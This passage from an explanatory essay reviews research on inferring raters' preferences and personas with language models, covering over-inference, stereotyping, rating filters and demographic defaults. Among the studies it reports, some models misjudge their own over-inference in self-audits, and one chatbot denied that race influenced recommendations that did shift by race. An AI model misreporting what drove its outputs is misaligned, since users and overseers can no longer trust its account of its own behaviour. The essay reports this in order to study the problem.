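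The example also assumes that the six choices are independent, which may overstate how much evidence they provide. Ryan and colleagues turned each set of responses that a PRISM participant had scored into pairs, leaving out pairs with close scores. Four responses can yield six pairs, so a single judgment can be counted as six. The median participant in their benchmark had 22 pairs from five conversations. If all six choices in the example came from one circumstance, such as reading on a phone that day, they would be no more evidence than one choice, and the probability of "no particular reason" would still be 50%.

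### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

When participants joined PRISM, they each wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model. This gives researchers a rare chance to compare inferred profiles with what people wrote about themselves. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each person's statement was a strong match for the persona that SynthesizeMe had inferred from that person's choices, then repeated the test with a randomly selected participant's statement.

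With the 70B model, 56.1% of personas matched their own user, while roughly 46–47% matched a random one. The 8B model's personas matched their own user 50.2% of the time and a random user at a similar rate. The 3B model's personas matched their own user only 26.5% of the time, but this was still higher than their rate for random users. The difference was statistically significant for the 70B model, so its personas contain some information about what people want.

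The personas contain little information specific to their own users. Suppose a developer finds an unnamed persona and thinks it equally likely to belong to either of two participants. Learning that it matches the first participant's statement would raise the probability that it belongs to that participant from 50% to only about 55%. If some personas always matched their own user and the rest matched no better than they would match a stranger, fewer than a fifth would be the kind that always match.

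The high rate for random users is further evidence that many of these personas are generic enough to fit almost anyone. People tend to accept such general descriptions as personal insights, which psychologists call the Barnum or Forer effect. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of people on Chinese social media who use language models for fortune-telling, gives this effect as a main reason many of them find DeepSeek's readings strikingly accurate. They supply the details from their own lives, and a rater who agrees with an inferred profile may be doing the same.

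A generic profile can be true of a rater without helping to predict their choices. That may be why the 70B model's personas matched people's statements better than the smaller models' personas did, yet slightly lowered the judge's accuracy when it had no other information.

However, this may be partly because the participants' statements were vague. If a participant wrote only that they wanted accurate information, many specific personas would count as a match. Comparing with random users accounts for a lenient judge, but it can't show whether the personas or the statements were vague. A failed match is also not always an error, since a persona may correctly describe a taste that the participant did not think to mention. The test checked only guesses about what people want from a language model, not guesses about their occupation, their background or why they made any particular choice.

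### Preferences and mistakes

Guesses about motive face a further difficulty. People make mistakes, so a choice depends on how someone acts on their preferences as well as on what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analysed what an observer can learn about both from behaviour alone. They represent the preferences as a reward function, R, which gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns these values into behaviour, π, and includes all the person's errors and biases. An explanation fits the behaviour if

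p(R) = π

Three raters could each pick the short answer six times for different reasons. The first prefers short answers and clicks on the one they like. The second prefers long answers but has misread the interface and thinks that a click removes an answer. The third has no preference and clicks at random. The developer sees the same record for all three, but should train towards short answers for the first, towards long answers for the second and towards neither for the third.

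Armstrong and Mindermann prove that three explanations of a person's choices fit any behaviour. In one, the person wants exactly what they choose. In another, the person wants the opposite and always picks what they value least. In the third, the person values nothing and would behave the same way whatever the rewards were. A longer record would normally expose a rater who clicks at random, since only one in 64 such raters would pick six short answers in a row. A rater who always clicks the left-hand box, where the short answer happens to be, is a closer match to the third case.

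The proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so perfect prediction does not determine the person's preferences. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour.

The Bradley-Terry formula hides a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the difference between the two scores is multiplied by a number, c, for how reliably a rater acts on their preferences:

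P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−c(r_A − r_B))

A rater with c at 1 and a score difference of 0.8 picks the short answer 69% of the time. So does a less careful rater with c at 0.5 and a difference of 1.6, and so does one who misreads the buttons, with c at −1 and a difference of −0.8. The choices depend only on the product of c and the score difference. The standard formula sets c to 1 for everyone, which assumes that all raters are equally careful and none has misunderstood the task.

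Preferring simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, does not exclude the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three above need only a few more instructions. Reversing both the preferences and the planner also takes very little code, so the explanation that a person wants length and acts against it is about as simple as the explanation that they want brevity and act on it.

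A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to state how strongly each bias affects each decision, including why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simpler explanations would then favour the unrealistic ones. This last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. Their proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

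Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because their result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about people beyond simplicity. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would let an observer infer the rest, given enough data.

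The modest assumption that nobody wants gibberish helps distinguish the three raters. If a developer adds a few comparisons between a sensible answer and a string of random words, the rater who misread the interface will keep choosing the random words. Moving the sensible answer between sides will expose the rater who always clicks on the left.

Knowing someone's bias can even make their choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole who could head for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about the preference. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the reward they value more. Similarly, if a developer knew that a rater always judged answers by their first line, the rater's choices would reveal a lot about which first lines they liked.

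Language models learn from a lot of human writing about why people do things, so they may have picked up many of the assumptions that people use to understand one another. Most readers would find it more likely that a rater "wanted a quick answer" than "misread the buttons", and a language model would probably rank the two explanations the same way. For ordinary choices, these assumptions are a sensible place to start.

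But such assumptions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and conclude that an account of someone's motives partly reflects the background of whoever gives it. Language models differ too. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied methods that summarise a preference dataset as a short list of principles. Verdicts based on principles from different models agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for principles from the same model. Explanations of one person's choice rest on far less data than summaries of a whole dataset, so they could well vary more. A developer who switches to another model may therefore get a different account of the same raters.

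### Explaining a rating away

A wrong guess about motive does the most damage when a developer uses it to discard ratings. If most raters prefer the twelve-step answer to the wine-stain question, a developer might ask a language model why a few chose the two-line one. The model might reply that they were careless and skimmed the longer answer, which is plausible and probably true of some of them.

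Suppose 10% of ratings come from people who click without reading and pick each answer half the time. Among the careful raters, 80% prefer the long answer and 20% the short one. Votes for the short answer then include careless votes equal to 5% of all ratings and careful votes equal to 18%. If the model labels every vote for the short answer careless, it is right only 22% of the time. A developer who discards those votes loses 3.6 careful votes for every careless one, and keeps the other half of the careless votes because they agree with the majority.

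The guess becomes more accurate as the minority shrinks. If only 5% of the careful raters liked the short answer, just over half of its votes would be careless. Discarding unpopular ratings therefore looks most reasonable when a sincere minority is smallest and would be harmed most by losing votes.

The effect on training can be large. In the earlier example, 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like nuanced caveats. If a filter deletes half of the minority's choices and none of the majority's, the split becomes 75% to 25%. The difference between the reward model's scores for the two kinds of answer rises from 0.41 to 1.10. With β at 5 in the idealised last step of training, the assistant then gives direct answers 99.6% of the time instead of 88%.

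Some ratings do deserve to be removed. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers with no real opinion behind them.

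In another 14 cases, the researchers concluded that the person was probably weighing real considerations differently each time. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Such ratings still reflect what the person cares about, which a label such as "careless" would hide. The researchers relied on their own reading of each case and classified only inconsistent ratings, so the results can't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

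The figure of 18.6% for changed harm verdicts comes from another dataset and a different measure of inconsistency. The dataset is from *PluriHarms* (2026), for which raters in the United States scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

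inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged less than 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters. The researchers then simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from all of them, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not give the total number of prompts used to calculate the 18.6%.

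Filtering in this study thus means dropping half of the raters, which is much more drastic than removing a few unreliable ones. Dropping a random half would also change some close verdicts, but the paper does not report that comparison. The paper also says filtering moves the average harm score by 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. If both halves rated equally often, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

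The measure may count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about cruelty to animals, from mild to graphic. One rater gives each of them 90 points, and another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first has no variance within the theme and counts as perfectly consistent, while the second looks unstable. The second also has a lower average, so the measure could produce some of the link the researchers found between inconsistency and leniency. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect raters to score a graphic prompt about animal cruelty well above a milder one, but a rater who did so would look less consistent on the theme measure.

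*PluriHarms* reports that both the content of a prompt and the rater's perspective shaped judgments of harm, and that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than predictions based on consensus. Some of the lenient raters therefore probably held real views that filtering would remove. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves warn that strict thresholds can exclude valid ratings, and they leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

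Consistent ratings don't show why a rater chose them, even when consistency is measured well. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own meaning every time and pass any test that repeats questions, but a model that attributes their disagreement to different values would be wrong about both.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a single rating cannot show whether it reflects a genuine preference. Guessing who the rater is would not help much either, because demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in both datasets. A model that reads "busy professional" and concludes that the rater was careless has almost no evidence for that conclusion.

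## Invented and stereotyped attributes in inferred profiles

A label such as "busy professional" needs its own evidence before anyone draws conclusions from it. Suppose a rater has picked the shorter response to five of six household questions and mentioned in one prompt that she is a nurse, and a model then writes three statements about her. "Usually prefers short answers to practical questions" is a supported inference because it generalizes only slightly from her choices. "Wants a gentle, reassuring tone" is a stereotype because it rests on a belief about nurses, and none of her choices involved tone. "Has two young children" is an invention because neither her choices nor her job suggests it.

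Stereotyped and invented attributes are both over-inferences, meaning claims about a person that the available evidence does not support. Either could still be true. For example, a nurse may well have the two children that a model guessed.

Real profiles often mix the categories in one sentence. Balepur and colleagues print a persona from a dataset of vocabulary memory aids. It describes someone who would prefer an aid that links "zephyr" to a breeze calming frightened sailors: "The user is a romantic thinker and prefers poetic, emotive associations." The preference for poetic, emotive associations follows fairly closely from the choice, but "romantic thinker" is a personality trait inferred from a liking for one memory aid.

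### How often models go beyond the evidence

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) reports the largest measurement of over-inference. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model under test sees only three statements, usually about the user's job and a hobby or two. One user says that he is a software engineer in Seattle, that he enjoyed rock climbing last weekend and that his cat knocked over his coffee. The model then completes six tasks for him, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing his home.

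The researchers ran 12 models from seven families. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into four categories. Grounded claims restate one of the three facts. Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further, such as "might be a night owl" about someone who was watching anime at 4 a.m. The other two categories are stereotypes and inventions, and

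over-inference rate = (stereotypes + inventions) / all claims

Every model over-inferred, from 35% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On average, 31.1% of a model's claims were inventions and 10.5% were stereotypes. Inventions were about three times as common as stereotypes in this test, although critics of inferred profiles tend to worry about stereotypes.

The rate depended heavily on the task. The table gives the percentage of claims in each category across all 12 models.

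| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Invention | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0 | 27.2 | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Write a recommendation letter | 12.0 | 39.8 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0 | 38.2 | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
| Plan a weekend trip | 26.0 | 35.3 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0 | 37.5 | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
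| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0 | 32.9 | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

A model can use the three facts it is given to choose a gift for a rock climber. Those facts include nothing about the engineer's home, so the model bases its description on his occupation ("modern and functional") or uses details that would suit anyone, such as warm lighting and a few plants. Recommendation letters contain few stereotypes but the most inventions, because such letters are expected to describe achievements and the three facts include none.

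To test whether stereotypes mattered, the researchers designed 50 of the users to fit common expectations, 50 to defy them and 50 to do neither. One counter-stereotypical user is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and has just lifted 500 pounds. Models over-inferred 44.8% of claims about stereotypical users and 37.0% of claims about counter-stereotypical ones, and the rate was higher for stereotypical users in all 12 models. Stereotyped attributes account for 5.1 points of the 7.8-point gap, and invented attributes account for the other 2.7.

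The over-inference rate for neutral users was 43.9%, almost as high as for stereotypical users, so stereotypical facts hardly increased over-inference. It seems more likely that surprising facts reduced it, perhaps because learning that a weightlifter knits makes the person's other attributes harder for a model to predict. If the same holds for raters, models will make the most unsupported guesses about people whose records look ordinary.

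### How far the result carries over to raters

MirageBench is about users of an assistant, and some of its tasks call for guesses, as when someone who has never described their home asks what it looks like. The scoring is also strict. A person who requests a dating profile presumably wants to meet someone, but the judge had instructions to count that claim as unsupported unless one of the three facts backed it. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rates an upper bound on some tasks. They checked the judge against one human annotator on 400 claims, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. This shows that the judge applied the definition as a person would, but the definition may still be too strict.

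Writing a profile of a rater differs from all six tasks because it explicitly calls for inference. When the researchers asked the models just to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts and explain each inference, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because a claim can lack support without being incorrect, but it suggests that models are much more careful when inference is the stated task. However, Balepur and colleagues' persona template resembles the recommendation letter, because it requires an attribute even when the evidence supports none.

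Studies of real people have produced results similar to MirageBench's. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used Llama 3.3 70B to extract lasting attributes from chatbot conversations, some synthetic and some from 47 real users. Three annotators checked 1,983 of these attributes against the conversations. They found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real rather than synthetic, so tests on synthetic users may understate the difficulty. The annotators often disagreed, and their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

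GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 cases that annotators had marked as uncertain. In 53.9% of them, the model that inferred the profiles had generalised too far, for example by writing that someone "is learning French" after one request for a translation. Another 20.3% had no visible evidence to support the inference. In 16.1%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the person, such as five years of marketing experience that appeared only in a fictional cover letter.

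Profiles of raters are prone to both kinds of mistake. A profile based on one click generalises from a single instance. Raters also often judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote, so a model that describes the wine-stain rater as a careless host with a cotton shirt may be describing the prompt's author. Many such errors can be fixed, though. In a small trial on 250 attributes, Zhang and colleagues used a trained classifier to flag attributes and had the model revise them. The share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

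### Self-audits and accumulating guesses

After each MirageBench task, the model reviewed its answer and sorted its claims into the four categories. Qwen3-8B classified 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest figure of any model, while the outside judge classified 48.7% that way, the highest. Kimi K2.5 reported the most, 58.2%, compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings).

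That tendency is uncertain. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, or up to +0.14 when the calculation allows for several models coming from the same family. The data therefore fit anything from a near-perfect reversal to no relationship, but they make it unlikely that self-reports rank models in roughly the right order. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label. A lenient model labels nearly everything "reasonable", so its low figure reflects its labelling more than its behaviour.

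Within a single model, the audits were more informative. In pairs of answers where one had more over-inference than that model's median and the other had less, the self-audit gave the worse answer the higher rate 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

A developer may also keep a profile and update it as new ratings arrive. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot of this kind of memory, with two fictional users and eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and the model dropped only 0.4% of them from one round to the next. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user in round two and kept it after round seven, when the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The researchers found no case in which any model withdrew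 an inference because a later message contradicted it.

Two users are too few to estimate rates, and the number of guesses grew partly because the instructions told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But the instructions did allow corrections, and the case of the first-time visitor to a big city seems to have clearly called for one. GPT-5.4 nano, however, ended with about as many guesses as it started with, because it replaced around 82% of them each round.

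### Identity from indirect cues

A model can also act on a guess about identity without writing it down. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. In some, the user said nothing about themselves but asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or traits stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup with Asian people. To detect the model's guess, the researchers asked for it directly ("What is my race?"), made requests whose answers depend on identity, and trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations.

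When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The probe for Gemma 2 9B, however, classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of neutral ones. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B did so in 24.6% and 0%, respectively. The guess sometimes affected the output too. When the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

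Some of these guesses are defensible, because six stereotyped interests in a row may make one group more likely than the others, and a classifier that has to pick a group will pick that one. Guessing from stereotypes is harder to defend after the user has stated their identity. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe for Llama assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Gemma's answers also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often. However, real conversations contain far fewer stereotyped cues than these templates, and a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

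Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the problem by pushing the models' activations towards the identity the user had stated. When the user had stated none, they pushed towards "no information" instead, and the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Most raters also have no stated identity, because preference datasets seldom record who they are.

Larger commercial models change their advice in response to similar cues. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 synthetic requests to seven chatbots, asking them to recommend universities or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or things people associate with a racial group, and some gave no sign of it. The researchers used official statistics to calculate what share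 of each recommended place's population belonged to the user's group.

Stating a user's race had the largest effect. Associated interests and organisations had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. The cues made an effect more likely to be found, because the researchers had asked the models what they linked with each race. But even dialect alone seemed to change the reasons the models gave. All the users had described the same transport needs, yet the models emphasised subways and buses to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and car access to Asian users.

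The researchers then asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes told Black users that race had played no part. In those cases, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no sign of race. Every model showed a significant difference of this kind for non-White users. Asking a model whether identity influenced a rater's profile is therefore unlikely to give a reliable answer.

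Ignoring identity also disadvantages users who are not White. When requests gave no sign of race, the recommendations closely matched those for White users, so other users had to reveal more to get an answer that suited them. Kantharuban and colleagues want models to personalise when users ask for it and to disclose when they do.

How far this applies to raters depends on what they have written. People in PRISM and Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, which can contain many cues about their hobbies, family and work. Someone who only clicks on responses to other people's prompts gives a model much less to infer from.

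### Leaving protected attributes out

The usual safeguard is to keep race, gender and other protected attributes out of the profile. Balepur and colleagues took this precaution and observed no protected attributes in their personas. This prevents the crudest errors and keeps a model's guesses about raters' race or religion out of training files.

A trait that gives information about a rater's group without naming the group is a proxy. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, and a model writes "economically conservative" in 70% of the conservatives' profiles and 10% of the liberals'. A rater whose profile contains the phrase has a 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%, chance of being conservative. If "tolerates offensive language" appears in 50% of one group's profiles and 46% of another's, the phrase raises the probability of the first group only from 50% to 52%. How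 much information a proxy gives depends on how differently the groups rate.

The shared value profiles that Sorensen and colleagues used to sort raters revealed much about raters' demographics on one dataset and little on another. On OpinionQA, a political survey, one profile attracted almost only self-described conservatives and another mostly liberals, although the model that wrote the profiles had seen no demographics. On DICES, a toxicity dataset, the four shared profiles each drew almost evenly from every demographic group.

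A proxy can be a supported inference rather than a stereotype. If someone's answers consistently favour lower taxes, "economically conservative" is a fair description, even though it also gives away their likely party. Four shared profiles predicted OpinionQA answers better than the raters' stated ideology did, so the profiles captured differences that the political labels miss. It is more worrying when a model infers a preference from a guessed identity. A model might guess from a question about dressmaking that a rater is a woman, assume that women like encouragement, and write "prefers warm, supportive answers". That profile would pass a check for protected attributes even though it is based on a stereotype.

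Proxies can also change how much each group of raters counts, even if nobody involved knows that the groups exist. For example, a filter might remove anyone whose profile includes the label "hurried". If two groups start out equal in size, and 30% of the first and 15% of the second have that label, the first group's share of the raters drops from 50% to about 45%.

Something similar happens when language models choose which social media posts to recommend. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models pick ten posts from each batch of 100. The posts came from 1,000 survey respondents who had reported their own demographics, and in the basic version the models saw only the text. Even so, authors aged 65 and over made up a larger share of the recommended posts than of those passed over, by 3.5 percentage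 points, while Black authors were under-represented by 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the model.

Subject matter partly explains the skew. The models strongly favoured posts about news and social concerns, which made up 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors and 15.3% of those by the youngest. Accounting for topic, length, tone and similar features shrank the typical demographic association by only about a third. Adding each author's demographics to the follower and like data given to the models changed little. Pagan and colleagues write that "demographic blindness does not imply demographic neutrality". They studied authors competing for attention, not raters, but a system that selects or weights ratings by inferred traits would be open to proxies in the same way.

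### When profiles group by wording

Proxies reflect real differences between people, but profiles may also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the people they describe. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, studied a film recommender that works from written profiles. One language model summarises a person's past reviews, and a second, smaller one uses the summary to predict how that person will rate a film.

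The profiles formed clearly separate groups inside the second model, and these groups looked like types of viewer. The researchers compared the groups with the genre that each of 1,500 users had actually reviewed most. The match was at chance, scoring 0.0008 on an index where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Each group contained roughly the same proportion of romance fans as the whole sample. The researchers conclude that the model had grouped the profiles by their vocabulary.

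Editing a profile didn't help much either. Changing one from romantic comedies to crime thrillers slightly raised the predicted ratings of both genres, by 0.09 points out of five for crime films and 0.06 for romances. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

This result is stronger evidence about one system than about written profiles in general. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute it to how the recommender was trained. It learned only from films that people had chosen to watch and review, so it could predict ratings fairly well from how generously each person rated and how good each film was, without matching tastes to content. Genre is also a coarse measure of taste, and a profile could still be right about someone's liking for slow pacing or good acting.

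The result helps explain why Sorensen and colleagues' groups were meaningful. They assigned each rater to the shared profile that best predicted that person's ratings, which at least tied each group to choices the raters made. The groups in the film study came from similarities between the model's representations of the profiles. A developer who groups raters by how alike their profiles sound may be grouping them by the phrases a language model tends to use.

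## What goes wrong when a model judges as someone else

A model can be right about who a rater is and still misjudge what she would think of a response. If a profile correctly describes her as a nurse, for example, the model still has to work out what a nurse would think of the response and whether this particular nurse would think the same.

One common error is flattening, or showing less variety within a group than its members really have. A model can also exaggerate the differences between groups. And a developer can apply a group's average to an individual member, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy. For example, say raters over 60 give a joke an average offensiveness score of 3.4 out of 5 and raters under 30 give it 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A model flattens the older group if it gives every member a score between 3.2 and 3.6, and it exaggerates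 the difference between the groups if it puts their averages at 4.0 and 2.2. A developer who has the correct averages but concludes that any given older rater will be more offended than any given younger one will be wrong for about a third of such pairs, if the scores follow a bell curve.

### People pulled toward their group's centre

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment by Stereotyping* that demographic profiles can make a model's answers more accurate on average while making individuals look more like typical members of their groups. Seven models answered 55 questions on behalf of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They answered once with no information about the respondent and once with a profile listing age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. The researchers define "alignment"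 as the correlation between a model's answers and the respondent's own, averaged across respondents, where 1 is a perfect match.

To measure the cost to individuality, they took each group's median answer to every question as the group's centre. They then counted the people for whom

distance from the model's answers to the centre < distance from the person's own answers to the centre

One survey question asks people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (competition is good) to 10 (competition is harmful). Suppose three people in the same age group answer 2, 5 and 9, the centre of the group is 5, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 6 for them. The first person's answer is 3 points from the centre, but the prediction is only 2 points away. The third person's answer is 4 points away, but the prediction is only 1. The second person's answer is at the centre, so the prediction is further out. Two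 of the three predictions are therefore closer to the centre than the person's real answer, a rate of 67%. The study measures distance across all 55 questions and averages the rate over groupings by the six attributes.

If another random member of the group answered instead of a model, the rate would be about 50%, because either of the two members is equally likely to be nearer the centre. The table compares the models with that baseline. In the last column, the model read a conversation with the user instead of a profile.

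| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Pulled toward centre, profile | Pulled toward centre, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
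| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised alignment for five models, and each of the five moved its answers toward the group's centre for more than half of the respondents. The researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to estimate how often this would happen by chance. The five models exceeded the chance rate on all six attributes, so their answers had moved toward the respondent's own group and not just toward the overall average. Six of the seven models showed less variety within groups than the real respondents did, and five exaggerated the differences between groups. Profiles lowered alignment for Qwen2.5 7B but still moved its answers toward the group's centre for 69.4% of respondents.

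A high rate is partly what good statistical practice would produce. The profiles contained nothing about a respondent's own values, and when you know only someone's group, the safest guess is the group's typical answer. A model that always gave that answer would score close to 100%. The models had almost no evidence about individuals, so the result doesn't show that they ignored it. But it does show that a gain in alignment isn't evidence of personalisation, and that a thousand answers produced this way are a poor substitute for surveying that many people.

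A low rate isn't necessarily good either. If the model in the example had answered 10 for all three people, the rate would have been 0% but the predictions would have been terrible. Conversations reduced the rate for every model, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as a partial recovery of individuality. That is plausible for Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ 32B and Qwen2.5 72B, which kept most of the alignment they had gained from profiles. But GPT-5.1's alignment was 0.54 after conversations about careers and 0.57 after conversations about investment, both lower than with no information. DeepSeek-V3's also fell below its starting point. These two models' answers moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person.

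The answers could hardly have got much closer, because GPT-5 had written the users' side of the conversations from the same demographic profiles. In a check on 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models gave answers further from the group's centre than they did with profiles. The check measured only distance from the centre, so it doesn't show whether the answers suited the people better.

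The length of the conversation affected the results for some models. GPT-5.1 pulled 85% of people toward the centre after one turn about careers, 81% after three and 24% after five, while Qwen2.5 72B stayed above 70% throughout. In a preliminary test with GPT-5.1, adding notes about a person's values to the demographic profile raised the rate from 81% to 93%. The notes were correlated with demographics, which may explain the increase. A profile that includes both "nurse" and "values caring for others" could likewise give a model the same stereotype twice.

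### The rater a model resembles by default

A model is not neutral just because it is given no rater profile. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 human raters. The raters had scored the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails on five-point scales, with about six ratings per text.

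The researchers compared full distributions of ratings, because two groups can have the same average and still disagree. One Reddit comment in their data attacks laws about what women can do with their bodies. Of four men, two gave it the second-lowest rating for offensiveness and two gave it the middle one. Of four women, two found it not offensive at all, one gave it the middle rating and one the highest. The averages are identical. The study's score is based on how far one set of ratings would have to move to match the other:

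fit = 1 − (average steps moved per rating) / 4

Changing the men's ratings to match the women's takes four steps in total, an average of one per rating, so the fit is 0.75. When Llama 3.1 70B judged the comment as a woman, it assigned an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and 1% to the two highest ratings combined. That answer barely allows for the disagreement among even these four women, who are too few to represent women in general.

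When given no profile, most models fitted White raters better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap in fit between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving 19% of the ratings by one step. With the three tasks combined, every model fitted college-educated raters best. The models fitted men and women about equally well.

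Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, found a similar lean in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' ratings were further from Black raters' than from White raters', by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and about 0.15 on politeness. On offensiveness, the distance between the models' ratings and a person's also grew by 0.01 points with each year of the person's age, or 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Still, demographics explained little of the difference between the models' ratings and people's.

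Other researchers consider such leanings too small to worry about. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) collected about 75,000 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four datasets. The estimated probability that a model agreed with a rater from a particular group was always between 0.46 and 0.55. The amount of disagreement among raters about a text predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did. The direction of the leaning also varied with the data. All three models agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters about toxicity in another dataset.

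These findings conflict less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues combined all non-white raters into one group, which may have hidden part of the effect, since Schäfer and colleagues found a significant gap for Black raters but none for Asian or Hispanic raters. Brown's measure also counted only exact agreement, so it treated a rating one point off the same as one four points off. However, all three studies took their offensiveness and politeness ratings from one dataset, POPQUORN, which has fewer than 800 American raters for these two tasks. The evidence that models lean toward White raters is therefore less independent than three separate papers would suggest. The toxicity result is also a good reason not to assume that models lean this way everywhere.

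### What a demographic profile changes

The obvious remedy is to tell the model whose judgment to give. Brown and colleagues didn't test this, but Occhipinti and colleagues did. Adding a rater's demographics to the prompt improved the fit of 10 out of 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it improved the fit of five, made no difference to two and worsened the fit of the other five.

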